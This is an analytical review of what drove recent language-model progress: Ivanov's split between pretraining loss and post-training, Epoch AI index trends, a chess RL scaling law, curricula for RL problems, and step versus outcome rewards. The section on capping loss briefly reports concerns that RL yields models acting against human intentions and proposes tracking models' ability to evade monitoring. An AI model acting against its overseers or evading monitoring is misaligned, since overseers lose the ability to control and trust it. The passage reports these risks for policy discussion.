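- Loss on a sample of text measures the quality of a base model imperfectly. Because loss and release date move together, the regression will credit some of the base model's contribution to the date, which makes 52% too high.
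- Every model in the sample is already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump that reasoning brought. For DeepSeek, that jump was worth about as much as a year of Ivanov's trend. Over a period starting in early 2024, the share would probably be higher.
- The 6.9 comes from all 19 models and the 13.3 only from those that set records, so the two rates describe slightly different groups.

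The date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over time. Developers ran more RL, let models think for longer, and may have trained on the answers of stronger models. Open-weight developers can copy methods that closed labs discovered, so their gains at a fixed loss may be a poor guide to what the leading labs could achieve. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

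### Why the other half isn't simply scale

If 6.9 of the 13.3 points came at fixed loss, the remaining 6.4 presumably came mostly from better base models. That gain is not necessarily due to scale, because a base model can reach a lower loss without a larger training run. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show that capability is only loosely related to the size of the training run.

| Model | Released | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | ECI |
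|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.16 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.23 | 141 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 150 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by seven points with about a sixth of the compute. GPT-4's compute is uncertain, but V3 used less than half as much even if the true figure is at the bottom of the 90% interval. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, according to the central estimates. These scores include the effects of post-training, so the table doesn't show how efficient the base models were on their own. Post-training took under 4% of V3's compute, but R1 shows that a modest amount of later training can make a large difference.

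In the previous section's rough calculation for OpenAI, extra compute accounted for a third to a half of the fall in loss. If the same were true of open-weight models, larger pretraining runs would account for about 16% to 24% of their total progress. This range is the product of two uncertain estimates, so it is useful mainly for showing that much of the progress that didn't come from post-training may not have come from scale either.

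The half of the gain that came after pretraining also involved scale. Longer RL runs and longer answers both use more compute, and Ivanov's method can't separate their effects from those of better-designed training.

### When progress sped up

Another approach is to look for when progress changed speed. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released up to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 that had set a new record on the index. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024.

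OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after that whole interval. They may still have caused the speedup, because the method could have dated it too early. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to ordinary and reasoning models, and found gains of 6 and 14 points a year respectively. The reasoning line was already almost five points higher on the day the first reasoning models appeared. The original method used connected lines, which can't jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the later scores. Extended backwards, the separate reasoning line meets the other in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was released.

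The recent pace of 14 points is 8 more than the earlier pace of 6, which suggests that 57% of it came from whatever reasoning models added, close to Ivanov's 52%. This assumes that the earlier 6 points came from pretraining and that pretraining kept contributing as much. But earlier models also had post-training, and OpenAI's loss had stopped falling. Epoch AI also notes that longer answers, heavier use of RL and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so we can't tell from the date of the change which of them mattered.

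A single trend for the industry also hides differences between companies. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, so the trend mostly describes OpenAI. Its models gained under three points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 18 in the next 11 months. Anthropic's fastest gains came later. Its best model gained about eight points in the nine months before Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, then 12.5 in less than seven months between that model and Claude Fable 5. Many of the scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and choosing the end points after seeing the data exaggerates such contrasts. Still, Anthropic had released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the arrival of reasoning can't easily explain faster gains that began nine months later.

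The records stayed close to a straight line through June 2026. If better pretraining were the main driver, the line should have steepened after OpenAI returned to it in February. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, was less than two points above the line, well within the normal scatter. This is only weak evidence against pretraining, because GPT-5.5's loss had merely returned to GPT-4.5's level, and most of the fall in loss came later in the year.

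### Are index points equal?

All these estimates treat a point on the index as the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale, which isn't guaranteed. Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks one underlying factor but says the factor is hard to interpret.

For the pairs with matching bases, the relative size of the gains can depend heavily on the unit. On the ECI, the gain from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is more than a third as large as the gain from GPT-4o to o3. In doublings of the time horizon, it is only about a sixth as large (half a doubling, compared with more than three).

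Claims about acceleration are especially sensitive to how the scale is spaced. Stretching the upper part would make steady progress look like a speedup, and compressing it would make the same progress look like a slowdown, without changing the order of any two models. Ivanov's 52% is less sensitive because it compares two rates over the same 18 months and much the same range of scores. It still depends on the spacing, though, because the regression assumes that a given fall in loss adds the same number of points to a weak model as to a strong one.

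Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the test. Epoch AI found a speedup on three measures that mostly cover mathematics and programming: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. It found none on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. RL training hasn't focused on that kind of work. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data to compare with, so it could have missed a speedup. Still, the share of progress that comes after pretraining may well be smaller on tasks that labs don't train for.

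### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Historical data can't show what would have happened if a lab had divided its compute differently between pretraining and post-training. Finding out requires an experiment that varies both, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

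They trained small language models to read games as text, with four tokens for each move. In pretraining, the models predicted the next move in human games from the website Lichess. A short supervised stage then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained by RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for getting every move right and 0 otherwise. The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on models with 20 million to 680 million parameters, and fitted this law to pass rates on puzzles of medium difficulty:

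pass rate = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

*L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the number of operations used for RL. The bracket is zero when *C* is 10²⁰, so *f* is the pass rate after that much RL. The fitted *f* is about 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L), which rises steeply as loss falls. The slope *g* is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with pretraining tokens, *T*, and more weakly with parameters, *N*. With ten times as many pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly 1.7 percentage points more.

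RL didn't make up for a weak base model. As the models got more RL, their ranking followed their pretraining loss more closely, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99.

This makes any division of credit partly arbitrary. The next table applies the team's fitted formulas to two base models that differ by 0.05 in loss. The formula for scores before RL is the less accurate fit of the two.

| Pretraining loss | Pass rate before RL | Pass rate after 10²⁰ operations of RL |
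|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |

Going from the weaker base without RL to the stronger base with RL adds 18 points. RL contributes 8 of those points (less than half) if we add it before improving the base, and 14 (more than three-quarters) if we add it afterward.

Shen and colleagues also used the law to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share grew with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, but pretraining still received most of the compute. A range of splits near the best one gave almost the same pass rate.

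A lab can't safely use these percentages to plan a large run. When the team left out one model size at a time and predicted its results from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest. A lab would also need to predict results for models larger than any in the fit. Extending the trend in RL's share to a trillion-parameter model would give RL about half of the compute. But the largest budget in the search was 10²¹ operations, hundreds of thousands of times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

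The law also has to fail eventually, because it adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in RL compute and a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Only the models with 20 million parameters trained long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher ceilings. Loss also falls much faster with extra training data in chess than in ordinary text, which would change the best split.

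The main pattern seems to extend beyond chess. The team pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model, mostly on mathematical text, and ran RL from 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Later checkpoints again reached higher scores and improved faster during RL. Because the experiment used only one model size, it couldn't show how the best split between pretraining and RL changes with scale.

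### Would a cap on loss slow progress?

The size of the gain after pretraining matters for Pachocki's proposal that labs pace AI development with shared limits based partly on loss.

Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result holds for the leading labs. Slowing from 13.3 points a year to 6.9 would increase the time needed for a ten-point gain from nine months to 17. He points out that this slowdown might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

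The "at most" may not hold, because under a cap labs would move researchers and compute into post-training, which could push the rate above 6.9. But part of the recent gain from RL may have depended on better base models. If RL has a ceiling that depends on loss, as it did for the smallest chess models, progress under a long cap would eventually fall below half speed.

OpenAI has already been through something like a cap, since a limit at 0.90 would hardly have slowed its main models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. But RL was still cheap to expand at the start of that period, and a lab that already spends heavily on RL would have less room to compensate for a cap.

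Kaplan objects to relying on loss alone, partly because a cap could stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 would have reached a limit before o3, although o3 was more capable. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he also warns that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z, but it could be extremely capable.

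Kaplan worries most that a cap would push labs towards RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap could therefore slow progress while moving more of it into the riskier stage of training.

There is still a case for including loss among the limits. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would catch the efficiency gains that improve the base model, which a limit on compute would miss. To cover gains that don't improve the base model, Kaplan proposes also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how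 much AI is speeding up AI research.

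## Whether the difficulty of training problems matters, or only the amount of training

Ivanov estimates that about half of recent progress came from stages after pretraining, but the estimate can't separate the effect of better-chosen problems from that of more training. Controlled experiments can separate them, because researchers can give copies of one model the same number of attempts on different problems. So far they have done this with small models, mostly on mathematics and logic puzzles. Choosing among a fixed set of problems has usually helped a little or not at all, while making new problems as the model improves has sometimes helped a lot.

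### What the pass rate determines

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. It works like the divisor example, usually with eight or 16 attempts in a group, but the training program also divides by the group's standard deviation:

adjustment = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. The division gives a rare success extra weight, but the total size of the adjustments, ignoring sign, is two-thirds of the total with four right. If all eight attempts have the same score, every adjustment is zero.

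For a problem with pass rate *p*, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The chance that all eight attempts get the same score is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. Each formula gives the same value for a pass rate of 5% as for 95%.

| Pass rate | Variance | Chance that a group of 8 teaches nothing | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 8 |
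| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 10% | 9 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 14 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% | 24 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 104 |

A developer who replaces problems the model solves 5% of the time with problems it solves 50% of the time therefore gets about three times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. This gain is useful, but more attempts on the old problems would also produce it. Difficulty becomes a hard limit only when the model can solve nearly all or almost none of the training problems.

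The variance also measures only how much the scores differ, not whether the difference is worth learning from. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options has a pass rate of 25%, which gives three-quarters of the maximum variance, all of it due to luck.

### Filtering by pass rate

The simplest way to use these formulas is to discard problems that are too easy or too hard. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes it as common practice to sample several answers to each question and measure difficulty by the share that are correct.

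*Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for training models to reason about video, gives each question four attempts and keeps it only if exactly two are right. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. A question with the ideal true pass rate of 50% has only a 37.5% chance of passing this filter, so most of the ideal questions are discarded. The filter also keeps about 15% of the questions with a true pass rate of 80%.

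DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, filters during training by discarding groups in which every attempt got the same score. This needs no separate measurement, but the discarded attempts take as much compute to generate as the others, and a comparison that counts only training steps leaves that compute out.

Filtering can also remove problems that the model could have learned. Chen and colleagues had described some hard problems as unlearnable because models occasionally solved them but hardly improved. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1,023 competition problems. The model did learn the supposedly unlearnable problems, but slowly. Its pass rate on them rose by 4.2 points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 points for the problems labelled learnable and 38 for the easy ones. The original procedure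 would have excluded 218 problems for earning no reward, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, argue against discarding the easiest and hardest problems. Their method adds a reward for length that favours shorter answers on easy problems and longer ones on hard problems, so attempts at a problem still get different scores when all of them are right or all are wrong. A model can therefore still learn to be brief from problems it already solves every time. Compared with GRPO, the method raised accuracy by 1.85% and shortened answers by 12%.

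### Does the order matter?

The best evidence that a curriculum helps comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. They generated logic puzzles that ask which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules. A puzzle's depth is the number of layers of reasoning in its proof. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, until it solved 90% of new puzzles, and counted the training steps this took.

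The number of steps grew as a power of puzzle depth. A lower exponent is better because the number of steps rises more slowly as the puzzles get deeper. The team compared three ways of choosing puzzles, with three runs at each depth.

| Training puzzles | Exponent | Steps needed when depth doubles | Steps needed when depth quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth rises during training | 1.33 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
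| Random mix of all depths up to the target | 1.70 | 3.2 times | 10.6 times |
| Only the target depth | 2.36 | 5.1 times | 26 times |

These figures are for puzzles whose rules can combine several conditions with "and". With the richest set of rules, the curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

Every run in this comparison had the same 90% target, so the result shows how quickly models reached it, not whether they could surpass it. Measuring difficulty took no extra work, because the program that generated the puzzles also set their depth. The curriculum may have reduced compute by less than it reduced training steps, because it led models to start writing long chains of reasoning earlier, and longer answers take more compute per step.

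Training only on the hardest puzzles likely did poorly because RL kept rewarding bad reasoning that happened to end in the right option. Compute wasted on all-wrong groups is a less likely explanation, since guessing among four options gives a pass rate of 25%, and at that rate only 10% of groups of eight would be all wrong. Shallow puzzles would help because a model can solve them, so more of its right answers come from sound reasoning.

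The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the curriculum. On the random mix, plain GRPO had an exponent of 2.05, compared with 1.70 for DAPO. DAPO's filtering may explain part of that gap, but DAPO also changes how far a single update can move the model.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no such benefit. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They compared random sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, giving each the same number of updates. They then tested the models on harder problems than those used in training. The table shows some of the GRPO results for the hardest word problems.

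| Test problems | Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more steps in a chain | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| 11 or more steps in a chain | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| 11 or more steps in a chain | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| One step combining 16 or more facts | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| One step combining 16 or more facts | Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

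Training helped a great deal in some cases, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. Answers were also about equally long whatever the order. Order had almost no effect in supervised training on worked solutions either.

The two studies can both be right. Mordig and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of training and acknowledge that a curriculum might affect only how quickly a model reaches that accuracy, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. A random mix also works as a kind of curriculum. At first, the model learns mainly from the easy problems because it fails the hard ones every time. As it improves, it solves the easy ones every time and starts to learn from the harder ones. Ordering the problems by difficulty avoids the attempts that a random mix wastes, but it doesn't necessarily give the model anything new to learn.

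*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical condition for when ordering problems by difficulty should help. A curriculum saves attempts only if all its stages together are no harder than the final problem is for the untrained model, up to a constant factor. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training adds one step at a time, and the model masters each before the next, it needs about two attempts for a first success at each stage, or about 20 in all. But if the model already solves the full problem 40% of the time, the earlier stages are mostly extra work.

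Other results are mixed. *Actor-Curator* (2026) describes a system that learns which problems to select as training proceeds. On models with about 3 billion parameters, it reached higher peak scores than random sampling on most benchmarks, but those peaks come from the first 100 steps and may reflect only a faster start. *CanvasAnneal* (2026) tested a curriculum in which early attempts began with part of a correct solution in place. It used diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text instead of writing it from left to right. Accuracy improved on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the number puzzle Countdown. It did not improve on the easier word problems of GSM8K, and it did not improve in every test of tool use.

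### Is medium difficulty best?

If the variance were all that mattered, a developer should always train on problems with a pass rate near 50%. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested this on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One method used only problems that the current model solved three to five times out of eight. Another started with problems solved five to seven times out of eight and moved through five overlapping levels of difficulty to problems solved one to three times, advancing whenever progress stalled. The results are averages over three runs.

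| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO on all problems | 64.4% |
| Medium problems only | 64.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to problems solved 2 to 4 times out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 more updates on problems solved 1 to 3 times out of 8 | 64.1% |

Training only on medium-difficulty problems was no better than plain GRPO, even though these problems have the highest variance. The staged method did best in all three runs, but its lead over plain GRPO was 1.5 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. Going up one difficulty level removed the whole gain.

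The comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. Li and colleagues count only updates in which at least one problem was at the right level, which leaves out attempts on problems that were too easy or too hard. They also caution that the staged method used a smaller set of training problems, so their experiment compares whole procedures and can't isolate the effect of difficulty. However, they report the best test score that each of the three other methods reached at any point in training, which favors those methods.

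Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *ULTRALOGIC*. They generated three sets of 10,000 reasoning problems, covering 50 types of task. The sets differed in difficulty, which they measured by how often strong open models solved the problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on each set for two passes, with 16 attempts per problem in each pass, so every run had 320,000 attempts. The table gives the average change across six benchmarks, including AIME and ARC-AGI.

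| Training set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +3.2 points | +1.9 points |
| Medium | +1.5 points | +4.8 points |
| Hard | +0.5 points | +2.9 points |

On all six benchmarks, the smaller model gained most from the easy set and the larger model gained most from the medium set. This suggests that the benefit depends on how hard the problems are for the model being trained. If the easy set had simply contained better problems, it should have been best for both models. Liu and colleagues report that training worked best when the model solved about 40% to 60% of its problems.

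Choosing only medium problems added little on GSM8K because plain GRPO already had plenty of problems at a useful level there. The hard set had few such problems for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the two results need not conflict. Avoiding badly matched problems appears to matter more than finding perfectly matched ones.

This experiment is the best evidence here that the amount of training isn't the only thing that matters. The hard sets probably used more compute, since harder problems tend to produce longer answers. But two passes are too few to show whether hard problems raise final performance or only speed up learning.

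Properties of a problem other than its difficulty can also matter. Liu and colleagues call the variety of tasks the primary driver of improvement, although their two main experiments vary the difficulty and the reward. They also found that mistakes in only one to three of the 50 task types made training collapse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, after about 100 training steps, puzzles with the simplest rules had raised the average score on eight outside benchmarks by 2.3 points, and puzzles with the richest rules by 6.3. The kind of reasoning a problem requires can therefore matter even when the number of steps is the same.

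### Making new problems at the edge of ability

The largest gains come from a method that keeps generating problems. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, used programs that can write unlimited puzzles with adjustable settings. For a puzzle about dice, the settings include the number of dice and how many faces they have. The method keeps a list of settings and gives each a priority based on recent attempts:

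priority = (1 if any attempt succeeded, otherwise 0) − pass rate

With eight attempts, a problem solved once scores 0.875, one solved four times scores 0.5, and one solved every time or not at all scores zero. Unlike the variance, this score is highest for problems the model can barely solve. The full method averages the score over recent problems with the same settings and adds a small bonus for settings it hasn't tried for a while. It then creates new settings by making small random changes to promising ones, and sometimes tries settings from elsewhere in the range.

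The table compares it with the best of the other methods on each task, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Model | Training steps | Best other method | Frontier learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Countdown | Llama 3.2 3B | 200 | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Qwen3-4B | 200 | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
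| Largest island on a grid | Olmo3-7B | 500 | 52.0% | 73.7% |
| Dice probabilities | Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 33.3% | 71.8% |

For Sokoban and decimal arithmetic, the differences are small enough that the ranges across runs overlap. The differences in the two longer experiments are much more striking. On the dice task, the other methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while frontier learning kept improving. It reached 73% on the second-hardest group of test problems, while every standard method stayed below 6%. Frontier learning seems to have a higher ceiling, at least within 500 steps.

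Faro and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the dice task, random sampling from a fixed list of settings scored 31.9%. Prioritizing the most useful settings on that list scored 31.2%, so better selection alone gained nothing. Adding small changes that create new settings raised the score to 62.5%. Making those changes without prioritizing settings scored 47.1%, with large differences between runs. The gain therefore came mainly from new problems, and selection helped by showing where to make them.

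A method that randomly drew new settings from across the starting range at every step scored only 23.4%, probably because most of those settings produced problems that were too easy or too hard.

The comparison is fairly careful about compute. The method sets priorities using attempts that training makes anyway, so measuring difficulty requires no extra attempts. The team also gave DAPO the same total number of attempts, 256,000, rather than the same number of updates. DAPO scored 25.4%, below plain random sampling, although its results varied widely. Equal attempts may still use unequal compute, because harder problems often need longer answers.

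The main limitation is that the test is narrow. The test settings were new to the model, but the same program generated the training and test problems. A model that learns to handle more dice has extended one skill, which is little evidence of its general ability. The method also needs a generator with adjustable settings, which most useful tasks don't have.

### Starting from a failed attempt

Many existing problems become too easy as models improve. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make these problems harder again by cutting off one of the model's rare wrong attempts partway through and training the model to continue from there. In the divisor example, the model might have to start from the wrong factorisation in attempt B, notice the mistake and recover. The researchers choose the cut so that about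 half the continuations succeed.

They tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which already solved 83% of a set of 7,500 competition problems. They gave it 128 attempts at each problem and picked out 2,147 problems that it solved 121 to 127 times. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 40.6% |
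| All 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly mastered problems | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147, continued from failed attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| 2,898 problems not yet mastered | 41.7% |
| The 2,898, plus the 2,147 continued from failed attempts | 42.3% |

More training on the original problems barely helped, so this is another case where changing the difficulty got past a plateau. But new problems of medium difficulty worked about as well, and the average rose to 44.4% when the team allowed longer answers on them. Failed attempts can therefore substitute for new problems, and their main value is that a developer doesn't have to find new ones.

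In the combination in the last row, adding problems that the model hadn't mastered made the method less effective, although those problems were useful on their own. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these problems soon became too easy and diluted the training signal.

The method also made the model less affected by partial solutions, whether wrong or correct. When the team gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12 for the starting model. But the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by only 12 points, compared with 20 for the starting model. Practice at recovering from mistakes seems to have made the model less likely to follow good reasoning.

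A second round of training with new failed attempts raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%. Continuing with the old attempts for just as long gave no improvement, so these problems also stop helping after enough training.

### What it costs to measure difficulty

Measuring difficulty can take more compute than the training it is meant to improve. To estimate starting pass rates, Li and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 7,473 problems, or about 239,000 in all. One training pass through those problems with eight attempts each generates about 60,000, a quarter as many. Generating an answer takes less compute than also training on it, but a comparison that leaves out the 239,000 answers doesn't hold compute equal.

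Estimating a problem's difficulty from only a few attempts takes less compute but is unreliable. Suppose a developer labels a problem hard if its measured pass rate is 10% or less. With eight attempts, the model must get every one wrong for the problem to qualify. A problem with a true pass rate of exactly 10% would be labeled hard only 43% of the time. Chakma and colleagues measured how much two sets of hard problems overlap when the same model is tested twice, dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in either. With eight to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.63 to 0.73. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

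Difficulty labels also go out of date during training. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 problems through a plain GRPO run. Only 21% of the problems that started at medium difficulty were still medium at the end, and 65% of the final medium group had started at other levels. The ranking from easy to hard changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the start and the end. That may explain why a fixed order still did fairly well in their experiment, even though it was based on outdated pass rates.

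Methods that use less compute predict the pass rate from earlier results or from similar problems. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) compared several of them. Early in training, the best had a correlation of only 0.47 to 0.48 with pass rates measured from eight attempts. Some of that error comes from the eight-attempt measurements, so the predictions may be more accurate than the correlation suggests.

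Training doesn't seem to need precise difficulty labels. Kim and colleagues got 44.5% when they aimed for a pass rate of 50%, 44.2% when they aimed for 25%, and 43.9% when they aimed for 75%. Cutting every failed attempt at its halfway point, without measuring the result, gave 44.3%. Their full procedure used 5.3 billion tokens to find suitable problems and cut-off points, but they estimate that simpler sampling would need about 0.75 billion. Estimating difficulty from attempts made during training, as frontier learning does, avoids most of this computation.

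### Small models and short runs

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, and most have 4 billion or fewer, while Ivanov's sample of open-weight models goes up to 1 trillion. The training runs are small too. Kim and colleagues used about 480 GPU-hours for 1,200 steps, while the largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. So these comparisons provide no controlled evidence about models near the frontier.

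Difficulty may matter more at that scale, because a stronger model masters a fixed set of problems sooner and a longer run spends more of its time on problems the model has already mastered. Cursor reported this problem with Composer 2.5, but its account of a commercial product is not a controlled comparison. But a large lab may already have so many varied problems that random sampling always finds enough useful ones, in which case the null results for ordering would apply to it too.

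The Bitter Lesson implies that the advantage of hand-chosen problems should shrink as training runs get larger. In the dice experiment, the advantage of well-matched problems grew, because the other methods stopped improving. But a program chose and wrote those problems, so the result fits Sutton's preference for methods that can make use of more computation. It does count against the belief that repeating the same problems gives steady returns. In both this experiment and the one with failed attempts, extra training became worthwhile again only when the model had something harder to practise on.

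## Whether feedback on each step beats feedback on the final answer

When problems are chosen so that a model's attempts get different scores, the feedback determines what the model learns from those differences. Developers usually score only the final answer. Scoring each step has worked well for picking the best of many finished solutions, but it has a weaker record for training models.

### Which step earned the score?

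A single score for a long solution doesn't show which steps earned or lost it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

In the example of the divisors of 360, the outcome reward adjusted every step in attempts A and B by +0.5 and every step in C and D by −0.5. Suppose a perfect step grader gives 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, and the program subtracts that step's average grade across the four attempts. Each step is right in three of the four attempts, so a right step gets +0.25 and a wrong one gets −0.75.

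| Attempt | Outcome reward: every step | Step grader: prime factors | Step grader: exponents plus one | Step grader: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all right) | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| B (wrong factors, right answer) | +0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| C (wrong multiplication) | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| D (wrong exponents) | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

The outcome reward reinforces the bad factorisation in B and discourages the four correct steps in C and D, so it pushes five of the 12 steps in the wrong direction. The step grader pushes all 12 in the right direction.

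With enough attempts, most of these errors average out. Suppose one way of starting a long solution raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference from final answers alone takes about 800 attempts with each start, enough to make the gap twice its standard error. A good step grader might identify the better start in a single attempt. A developer can therefore either improve the feedback or run many more attempts.

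More attempts at the same problem won't correct the mistake in B, though, because that factorisation always leads to 24. The model would need other problems where the same kind of mistake gives a wrong answer.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and school math word problems from GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which provided 9,856 labels for training a model to grade individual steps. The team trained another grader only on whether final answers were right.

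Their form of RL generated 96 candidates, kept the one the grader scored highest, and trained the model to imitate it. The candidates were complete solutions for the outcome-trained grader and possible next steps for the step grader, which chose from 96 new candidates at each step until the solution was finished. Both methods generate roughly the same amount of text, so the comparison is close to equal in compute, apart from the human labels.

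| Training | How the team picked one of 96 test answers | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with the outcome-trained grader | That grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with the step grader | That grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

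Step labels made no real difference to accuracy, and they didn't improve the reasoning either once the outcome-trained grader was available. The 0.4-point gap in faulty reasoning is far too small to matter, since each rate could vary by almost seven points depending on how the team resolved disagreements between annotators.

The outcome-trained grader had partly learned to grade steps. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, probably because it is hard to predict when a solution with a mistake will still reach the right answer by luck, so the grader learns to give a low score whenever it detects a mistake. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K. Their step grader also had few human labels, and they had to start its training from the outcome-trained grader.

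Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried harder problems with far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained graders from the GPT-4 base model. For each of 500 test problems, they generated up to 1,860 solutions and took the one the grader scored highest. The step grader scored each solution by multiplying together its estimates of the probability that each step was right.

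Choosing solutions with the step grader gave the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained grader and 69.6% for a majority vote. The step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

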